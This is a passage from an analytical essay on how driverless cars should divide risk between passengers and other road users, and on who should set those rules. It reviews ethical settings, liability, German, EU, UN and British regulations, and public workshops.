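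| Setting x | Passenger's life counts for | Car hits the pedestrian if swerving puts the passenger's risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 other life | never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the most extreme settings, and leave regulators and courts to set the limit. When the passenger is not in danger, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

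Their most original argument for the knob is legal. A human driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes that choice is in no danger, so the plea might fail in many legal systems, and the programmer would have chosen between two innocent people. The knob gives the choice to someone whose own life is at stake.

This is ingenious, but Contissa and colleagues acknowledge that necessity requires a present danger, and a person who sets the knob before leaving home isn't in any. They also argue that someone who chose a setting in advance cannot claim that the car merely let several people die by staying on course. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should defeat that claim but not the plea of necessity. The knob might not protect the manufacturer either. Contissa and colleagues agree with Lin's *Here’s a Terrible Idea* (2014) that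 a company which offers an illegal setting would be liable along with the person who selects it.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who defend harm minimisation on grounds of self-interest, think that personal settings would leave everybody worse off. The table shows one person's risk, in invented units:

| | All other cars minimise total harm | All other cars protect their own passengers |
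|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises total harm | 1 | 3 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0.5 | 2 |

This is the social dilemma from the 2015 surveys, in which people wanted others to buy self-sacrificing cars. Economists call it a prisoner's dilemma, and here it raises everyone's risk from 1 to 2.

Some people would accept extra risk for the sake of others, but perhaps not for long. Suppose that the risks change in proportion to s, the share of other cars that protect their own passengers. The price of staying impartial is then:

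(1 + 2s) − (0.5 + 1.5s) = 0.5 + 0.5s

Someone willing to accept a loss of 0.6 would switch to a selfish setting once more than a fifth of the other cars had one, which would increase the loss for everyone else. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should impose a single setting. They doubt that carmakers could agree on one themselves, since the industry is global and customers would prefer something else.

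Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which might help discourage people from choosing them. In this game, a charge worth slightly more than 0.5 units of risk would keep people impartial if everyone started that way, but once everyone had switched to selfish settings, it would take a charge worth more than 1 to bring them back. Rich owners could still pay the charge and leave the people around them to bear the risk.

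The strongest objection to a mandatory setting is the 2015 researchers' warning that people may refuse to use the cars at all. If a quarter of the population kept driving ordinary cars at a risk of 5, and everyone else had a risk of 1, the average would be 2, no better than if everyone had chosen selfishly. The case for a mandate depends on how many people it would put off, which we can't work out from the game. The game also leaves out people without cars, and even if two mandatory settings were equally good for passengers, one could be much worse for cyclists than the other.

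*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a hybrid, in which the law requires a default setting but users keep some control. People often leave defaults alone. If nine in ten did so here, the average risk would be only about 1.15. But those who kept the default would have a risk of 1.2 and the selfish tenth a risk of 0.65, so the scheme would reward the least considerate people.

*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings, arguing that a car programmed to choose one life over another is bound to cause serious moral damage. But without a setting, the weights the car's planner uses for ordinary driving would still determine whom the car hits, and nobody would have considered how those weights would work in an emergency.

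Robotaxis change the incentives, because the company chooses the setting and its cars endanger one another's passengers. If a company owns a share f of the cars in a city and its rivals all minimise harm, switching to the protective setting changes its own passengers' risk from 1 to 0.5 + 1.5f, which is an increase if f is above a third. A dominant company would therefore have little reason to favour its passengers over people in other cars, but as much reason as before to favour them over cyclists.

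### Manufacturers

Companies know better than anyone what their cars can detect and how they behave in an emergency. They also pay when something goes wrong. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* warns that if a company ignored ethics and its car then behaved badly, there would be a strong case that it had designed the car negligently. Pedestrians can sue as well as passengers, so the threat of liability gives a company some reason to protect both.

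Minimising the maker's expected compensation would be a poor guide to fairness, because courts usually award more for the lost earnings of a high earner, so the car would steer away from the well paid. Competition creates a different bias. Contissa and colleagues point out that passengers choose which car to buy or rent, and that companies would therefore tend to put them first. Technical knowledge doesn't help much with these conflicts. *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the safest way to drive may sometimes be illegal, for instance when everyone else is speeding, and that the technology does not determine which value should take priority. The article calls for a public debate about these values and about what developers should have to disclose about the ones they build in.

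The public reacted badly in 2016 when Mercedes-Benz appeared to decide for itself whom its driverless cars would protect. According to Motor Authority, *Car and Driver* reported on 7 October that the cars would always put their occupants first, quoting Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance systems and active safety. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, thought that this policy would make the cars more attractive to buyers, but von Hugo himself argued that control was limited. A car could sacrifice its passenger without any certainty about what would happen next to the people it had tried to save, so he advised saving "the ones you know you can save".

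A rescue that might fail deserves less weight than a certain one, but ignoring it is unjustified. Suppose three pedestrians will certainly die if the car stays on course, and swerving will kill the passenger but give each pedestrian a 50% chance of surviving. Swerving would then save an average of 1.5 pedestrians and kill one passenger.

Within two weeks the company said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the official statement from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives", and that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany. It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. Jalopnik thought Mercedes could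 not have given a good answer, because a luxury brand would sound monstrous if it protected its owners and would struggle to find buyers if it did not.

Daimler's statement doesn't explain how a planner could pick a path without weighing the risks to different people. But in it, a large carmaker declines the authority to make the rule and calls for a broad international discussion instead.

### Ethics experts

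Germany's ethics commission consisted of 14 philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates. They spent ten months on the subject and tried out the cars, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Few members of the public could give it that much time. People trained in moral argument are also good at noticing what a rule implies. Before a car reached the road, an ethicist could tell an engineer that a formula for equality may reward the car for endangering someone without making anybody safer.

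TUM's interview with the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But it isn't obvious why a commission of 14 unelected members should decide either. Experts also disagree. In the emergency with the cyclist and the wall, three respectable theories led to three different paths, so a minister could largely determine the answer by choosing the experts.

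Keeling's point that a popular rule can still be immoral remains a good reason to consult experts in ethics. They can explain what is wrong with a proposal, and legislators who ignore the explanation have to defend themselves in public. Experts therefore have a strong claim to be heard, but being good at moral argument doesn't entitle anyone to impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

### Courts

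Courts already decide what drivers and manufacturers owe to other people, one case at a time. They hear evidence from both sides, including the injured person, and have to give reasons. Their usual tool is the duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

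B < P × L

Suppose an extra sensor costs $400 per car and lowers the chance that the car will ever cause a $3 million injury by 1 in 5,000. The expected saving is $600, which is more than the sensor costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. With this approach, the law can adapt as sensors become cheaper, and people don't have to agree on a moral theory first.

The weakness of relying on courts is that they judge one crash at a time, after it has happened. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries negligible risk, but the expected injuries across a large fleet are significant. A judge who examines a single turn may find nothing wrong with it, and people who were endangered but not hit usually have no claim. Rulings can also take years, different courts may disagree, and a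 company that settles privately leaves no precedent. Courts therefore seem better suited to enforcing a standard and exposing its gaps than to setting one for a whole fleet in advance.

### Citizens and their representatives

Himmelreich concludes from examples like left turns that the ethics of technology needs political philosophy, which studies how people who disagree can live under common rules. He and Keeling disagree about whether such rules also need a moral justification. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, think each of them is partly right. They argue that the rules need a moral justification, but that it cannot rest only on a theory many reasonable citizens reject, such as utilitarianism.

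Their solution comes from John Rawls's later work. Citizens of a democracy hold many incompatible religions and philosophies, which Rawls thought was the normal result of free people using their reason. They may still share some moral commitments, which he called an overlapping consensus. Public reason is the method of working these commitments into the most coherent system possible and accepting a rule only if it belongs to that system.

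For example, a city could defend low speeds near schools by saying that everyone has a right to bodily safety and that small children cannot yet judge traffic. Catholics, Kantians and utilitarians could all accept these reasons. But the city could not defend steering into the cyclist by saying that only the total number of deaths matters. It would need another argument for the same manoeuvre, such as that the rule improves everyone's odds, and it would have to show that people who mostly cycle could accept that argument too. The collective reflective equilibrium of Savulescu and colleagues is less strict, because it lets policymakers draw on a moral theory that many citizens reject.

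Public reason is good at excluding bad arguments, but it may still permit a wide range of rules. Citizens can agree that people outside the car deserve protection and still disagree about whether a cyclist's injuries should count double. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that some societies have much less in common than others, so the rules a government can justify may vary. They also want citizens to debate whether to allow the cars at all. If public reason permits several rules, a vote in parliament seems a fair way to choose among them, provided that voters can change their minds later.

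In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez separate politics from morality altogether. They say morality begins when a person asks "What shall I do?" about other people's interests, and politics begins when a group asks "What shall we do?" about its goals and how to reach them. They criticise Himmelreich for mixing the two. One of his examples is a passenger who is late for a meeting and would pay to override some of the car's safety features. They argue that whether the passenger should pay is a moral question, but whether anyone should be allowed to is a political one.

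Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues call their view political minimalism because it leaves each community to rank its own ultimate goals. A good political decision is one that promotes those goals. This respects disagreement between countries, but it could also justify sacrificing a minority. Suppose a city of drivers ranks short journeys above the lives of its few cyclists. By this standard, a rule that killed more cyclists to save time could be a good political decision. They can reply that most communities also value equality, and that someone could still condemn the rule on moral grounds. But the cyclists would probably say that the decision was politically bad too, even if a large majority supported it. The view also depends heavily on who counts as part of the community, since children and visitors use the roads but cannot vote.

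Treating these decisions as political also gives a better answer to Millar's worry about paternalism. Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish several ways in which automated driving affects people's autonomy, including their control over the driving, the freedom that mobility brings, and their opportunity to influence public decisions about transport. Passengers who lose the knob still have that last opportunity, and so do pedestrians, who could never use the knob.

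### Six workshops in Britain

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with members of the public, which the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility designed for the British government. The government wanted to know what people thought of a 2024 law's requirement that driverless cars be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The research was deliberative, which the department's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes as giving participants time to learn, consider other viewpoints and discuss trade-offs before forming a view.

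Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place:

| Place | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Leicester (urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Stirling (semi-urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk (rural) | 15 | 11 |

The 84 participants discussed road safety, watched a video about driverless cars and questioned an expert. They then worked through traffic scenarios and sorted different kinds of safety evidence. They filled in online surveys before and after the workshops.

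Nearly all participants thought the government should set the standard, and nobody suggested that companies should do it or "mark their own homework". Many raised this without prompting. They distrusted safety evidence directly from developers, who profit if the cars go into service, and wanted an independent body such as the Department for Transport or one of its agencies to check it. One driver in Leicester worried that companies would make the service amazing to get people hooked and then let it get worse. In the final survey, 35 of 84 people said they would most trust independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

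Opinions of the standard itself changed a good deal:

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Much of the change seems to have come from explaining the phrase. Many people had assumed that it described an average driver, and most of them thought that was not good enough for a machine. They were more supportive after the facilitators showed them a graph that put the standard well above average. Some still found the phrase too vague, including a driver in Stirling who complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means".

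Most drivers thought that the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed, although a few rural non-drivers became more critical. Participants usually described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and rarely in terms of low crash rates. Rural drivers also mentioned dealing with farm machinery and wildlife, and reversing on single-track lanes. Some participants wanted autonomous cars to show "common sense" or "intuition", which are hard to test.

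Workshops can reveal the reasons behind an answer. A survey could have found that 45% of people were unsure about the benchmark, but it probably wouldn't have shown that many of them had misunderstood how demanding it was. Separate sessions also let non-drivers describe their experience of the roads without drivers in the room. Participants could reject a role for companies that a survey's designers might have taken for granted.

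The workshops cannot show what the country thinks. The department says that the sample was not representative. Of the 84 participants, 35 chose independent certification, and even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. There was no comparison group. The organisers chose the expert, the graph and the scenarios, and other choices might have moved opinion differently. People who agree to attend a workshop for the government may also trust it more than most people do.

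The two groups also considered different questions. Robohub's readers were thinking about a child in front of a tunnel and leaned towards letting the passenger decide, while the British participants wanted the government to set a general safety standard. Someone could consistently hold both views. The workshops did not try to establish how a car should divide risk between its passenger and a cyclist. Drivers in Leicester listed managing "moral decisions" among the things a careful and competent car must do, but people can agree that a car needs rules for such decisions and still disagree about what the rules should be.

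## What rules have governments set, and how did they arrive at them?

Some governments have already settled part of what the British workshops left open. Germany and the European Union have written rules about whose life a car may put first. The United Nations and Britain have instead mostly set a standard for how well a car must drive, by comparing it with a good human driver.

### Germany's twenty rules

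The German transport ministry appointed its ethics commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. Rule 2 allows driverless cars only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. Rule 7 puts human life first when an accident is unavoidable, so a car has to accept damage to property or harm to an animal if this prevents injury to a person. Under rule 8, nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Rule 9 nevertheless puts limits on that choice:

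- A car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may set victims off against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The second and third parts seem to contradict each other, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare five. The commission answers that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the programming lowers everyone's risk to the same degree, it was also in the interest of the person it later kills. This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument from ignorance and has the same weakness, because a program that lowers the total risk need not lower the risk to someone who always cycles. Few programs would meet the commission's condition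 of equal risk reduction if regulators took it literally. The commission's members did not fully agree on whether a car should save as many people as possible when all of them are already in danger, and their report recommends further study.

The commission's members worked mainly from principles, especially those of the German constitution. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground. The ban on setting victims off against one another applies a similar idea to cars. Working from principles also allowed the commission to forbid any distinction by age, even though the Moral Machine later measured a strong preference for sparing the young.

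In 2021 the German parliament put part of the code into the Road Traffic Act, and a year later the EU adopted very similar wording:

| | German code, 2017 | German law, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life has the highest priority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No weighting of people by personal characteristics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No setting off of victims against one another | Yes | Left out | Left out |
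| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| People outside the car must not rank below those inside | Not in these words | Left out | Yes |

The German parliament therefore kept the parts that nearly every moral theory supports and dropped those on which the theories conflict. It also added a rule for a more common situation, in which a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because an unloading lorry blocks its lane. The car must then stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre to a remote human "technical supervisor", who decides whether it may go ahead.

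### Two sentences in a European annex

A carmaker in the EU needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) lists what the authority must check in fully automated vehicles that serve a set area or route, or that park themselves. The Commission adopted it without a vote in the European Parliament, after a committee on motor vehicles had given its opinion. A draft of the annexes (European Commission, 2021) has margin comments from Germany and the Commission's own research centre, including one about whether every vehicle needs a way to switch the system off.

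Most of the regulation is equally technical. In the original text, the two sentences about life and death are in Annex II, shortly before a rule about hazard lights. (The EU has since amended the regulation, and a consolidated version is dated March 2026.) The first sentence forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. It is almost a translation of the German law, which was presumably its source. The second forbids a car to put the lives of people inside it ahead of the lives of those outside.

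The second sentence has no counterpart that protects passengers. On Contissa and colleagues' dial, it rules out every setting above 0.5, where the passenger's life counts for more than a pedestrian's, but none below. A policy of saving "the one in the car" would therefore be illegal, but a developer could count a cyclist's injuries double, or follow Kauppinen and let the car's user bear more of the danger.

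Under the next provision, a car should take road users' vulnerability into account when avoiding a collision or making it less severe. This is easy to apply to a cyclist but harder with an 80-year-old, who is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old because of age, a personal characteristic. The two provisions are consistent if "vulnerability" means only lack of protection, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, but the regulation does not define the word.

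Neither sentence concerns numbers. Harm minimisation, maximin and a ban on redirecting danger all treat people alike whatever their age or sex, so a car could lawfully follow any of them and take any of the three paths in the emergency. Even braking, the safest path for the passenger, is lawful if the car brakes because it never swerves towards anyone, but unlawful if it brakes because it is programmed to give the passenger's life more weight. An inspector cannot tell which reason applies by watching the car and would have to examine the planner's weights, which is much harder if the planner is a neural network.

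The regulation also requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. The manufacturer sets the criteria for judging this and must consider, where available, accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. Because the test measures overall risk, a car that made its passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe could pass. The experts who advised the Commission in 2020 had recommended that no category of road user should be worse off.

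### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for cars that do all the driving. It adopted two texts because there are two treaties: UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without an approval system, such as the United States. Both cover fully driverless systems and those that hand control back to a driver in some situations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

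UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 is taking longer. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027 for every country except those that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. A government that does not respond can therefore be bound without its parliament voting on the text.

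Government officials wrote both texts with the car industry and standards bodies over about five years. The drafters agreed early on that no list of tests could cover everything a car might meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks), a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough), and monitoring once the cars are on the road. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) adds that the evidence has to combine simulation, track tests and real driving.

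The target level of safety is "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Gardner's summary also lists avoiding collisions and limiting the risks from failures, but no rule about whom to protect when a collision is unavoidable. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, commented on the draft in detail and did not mention such a rule either. If the final texts contain nothing more specific, EU countries will still have their own two sentences on this, and other countries will have to write a rule or go without one.

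One moral question did come up late in the drafting, in May 2026, when an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They postponed the matter to a meeting in July. Germany's rule 7 ranks animals below people in an emergency, but it doesn't specify how hard a car should brake for a dog when braking would only make the passenger uncomfortable.

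### Britain's ten principles

The British law came out of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the independent bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. The commissions asked the public whether the cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who answered wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice of standard to ministers.

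Parliament made part of that choice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with these cars than without them. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how the cars perform against them.

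The draft appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the public could comment until 9 September. Its ten principles are that a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
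7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The department started with the behaviours that people associate with good driving, which it had collected from a 2025 call for evidence and the six public workshops. It grouped them into five themes, which became most of the principles. The call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. A companion summary, also in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) series, lists 11 road safety and user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers among them, but no disability groups or academic institutions.

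Under Principle 7, cars should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. EU law forbids cars to weigh some of the same characteristics in an emergency, but the two rules are compatible because a car can slow down for an older person without endangering anybody else.

Principle 6 comes closest to a rule about distributing risk. Cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department explains this more strictly, saying that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Suppose that human drivers kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, as in Awad and colleagues' example, and that a driverless fleet would kill ten passengers and 22 cyclists. The explanation rules this out, but the principle may not, because someone could argue that two more cyclist deaths are not disproportionate when 70 passenger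 deaths have been prevented. A fleet that killed one passenger and 19 cyclists would satisfy both, although cyclists would get almost none of the benefit.

### Why there is no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a place among the safest few per cent of drivers. The department refused for three reasons. British trials are too small to produce enough data. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because danger varies by type of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. And the minister has to decide before the cars are on the road, but collisions can only be counted afterwards.

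The first reason is strong for deaths. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is roughly:

e^(−m × 5 / 1,000,000,000)

This falls to 5% at 600 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a single death before it could be reasonably sure of beating the benchmark, which is more than twice the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Britain has roughly 90 deaths and serious injuries per billion miles, so a company could be reasonably sure of beating that rate after about 33 million miles without either. A fleet could cover that in a few years. The department's reasons therefore justify authorising the first cars without a number, but they are weaker reasons for never setting one. The annual reports would be a natural place to set it.

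The department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody has defined one. This argument is odd, because the department concedes in the same document that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. Its other reasons are better. A higher standard would differ from the UN's, which could delay the cars and their safety benefits, and one respondent thought human drivers might behave more aggressively around overly cautious cars. However, a report by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

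### The United States and China

American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and do not need approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards. In January 2026 NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited public comment on the draft global regulation. NHTSA asked about technical merit, conflicts with existing standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data, but not about how a car should divide danger between people. Under the 1998 agreement, once the forum adopts a global regulation, the United States is expected to start incorporating it into its own rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing.

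Consumer Reports warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if nobody independent checks it, because the manufacturer alone would then decide whether its car was safe enough. In a survey it ran in December 2024, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this requirement in a streamlined form that it says focuses on safety-critical information.

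China supported the global regulation too. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### What a careful and competent driver would do

The driver standard does require a car to be safer than the average driver. Suppose that drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover a fifth of all miles and cause 60% of crashes. The other drivers then cause 40% of crashes over 80% of the miles, which is half the average rate. A car that crashes 30% less often than the average driver would still fail the standard. Under Britain's principle 10, data about human drivers should likewise come from people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published comparison is with human drivers in general, so even its very large margin does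 not directly show whether its cars meet the British standard.

The standard also places the burden of proof on the company but lets it choose what to prove. A British proposal for the UN's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), describes two approaches. One uses a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a good driver would react. The other compares the car's behaviour with that of good drivers. Under a second proposal in the same document, manufacturers may combine approaches, and "no single approach is presumed better". GlobalAutoRegs reports that officials were still revising the guidance in September 2026.

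An earlier UN regulation for motorway driving already used reference drivers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models separate the crashes a car is expected to avoid from those it is not. A simple version for a town street shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that the reference driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared once they have reacted:

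| Reaction time | Stops from 50 km/h within | Stops from 30 km/h within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 25 m | 12 m |
| 1 second | 28 m | 13 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 35 m | 17 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the first two drivers would stop in time and the third would not. A company that chose the third model could class the collision as unpreventable. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, none of them can stop from 50 km/h but all of them can from 30, so whether the collision counts as preventable depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going past the parked vans. Researchers can measure reaction times in a laboratory, but how much delay a driver should accept to protect someone who probably isn't there is a moral question, which the word "careful" does not answer.

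*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap in the EU regulation and the earlier UN one. Both define when a risk is unreasonable, but neither defines "risk" or "safety". People can then agree that cars must be safe but mean different things by "safe". Some mean that nobody gets hurt, while engineers mean that the remaining risk is tolerable. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison with a human driver as a general concept, but thinks regulators can't enforce it without objective criteria.

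Britain answers the charge of vagueness by testing behaviour. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as an examiner. This makes the standard much more concrete. But the department infers that if each car behaves like a good driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as good drivers. An examiner can infer a lot by watching someone drive for 40 minutes, because people who handle roundabouts and cyclists well can usually cope with a broken traffic light, but software may not generalise in the same way. Waymo's cars drove cautiously during the San Francisco power cut, but the fleet still blocked streets.

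Other respondents to the British call for evidence thought the standard was too low, and pointed out that people expect far more of railways and airlines than of drivers. This objection is weaker if a stricter rule would keep driverless cars off the road for several years, leaving people with human drivers, including drunk ones. Once driverless cars are common, though, that reason for accepting a lower standard no longer holds, because the alternative to a mediocre driverless car will be a better one. The UN does plan to revisit its rules, with final drafts of the next amendments due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

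Even a precise and demanding version of the driver standard would leave largely open how a car should distribute risk. A careful driver might pass the cyclist in the earlier example at 1.5 metres or at 1.7, and the choice shifts risk between the cyclist and the passenger. Britain's Highway Code is more specific. Drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and principle 1 would apply this to driverless cars. Both paths comply, but a car could no longer pass at one metre to protect its passenger from the lorry. The driver standard gives hardly any guidance in a crash dilemma, because nobody expects even a careful and competent driver to choose well between two victims.
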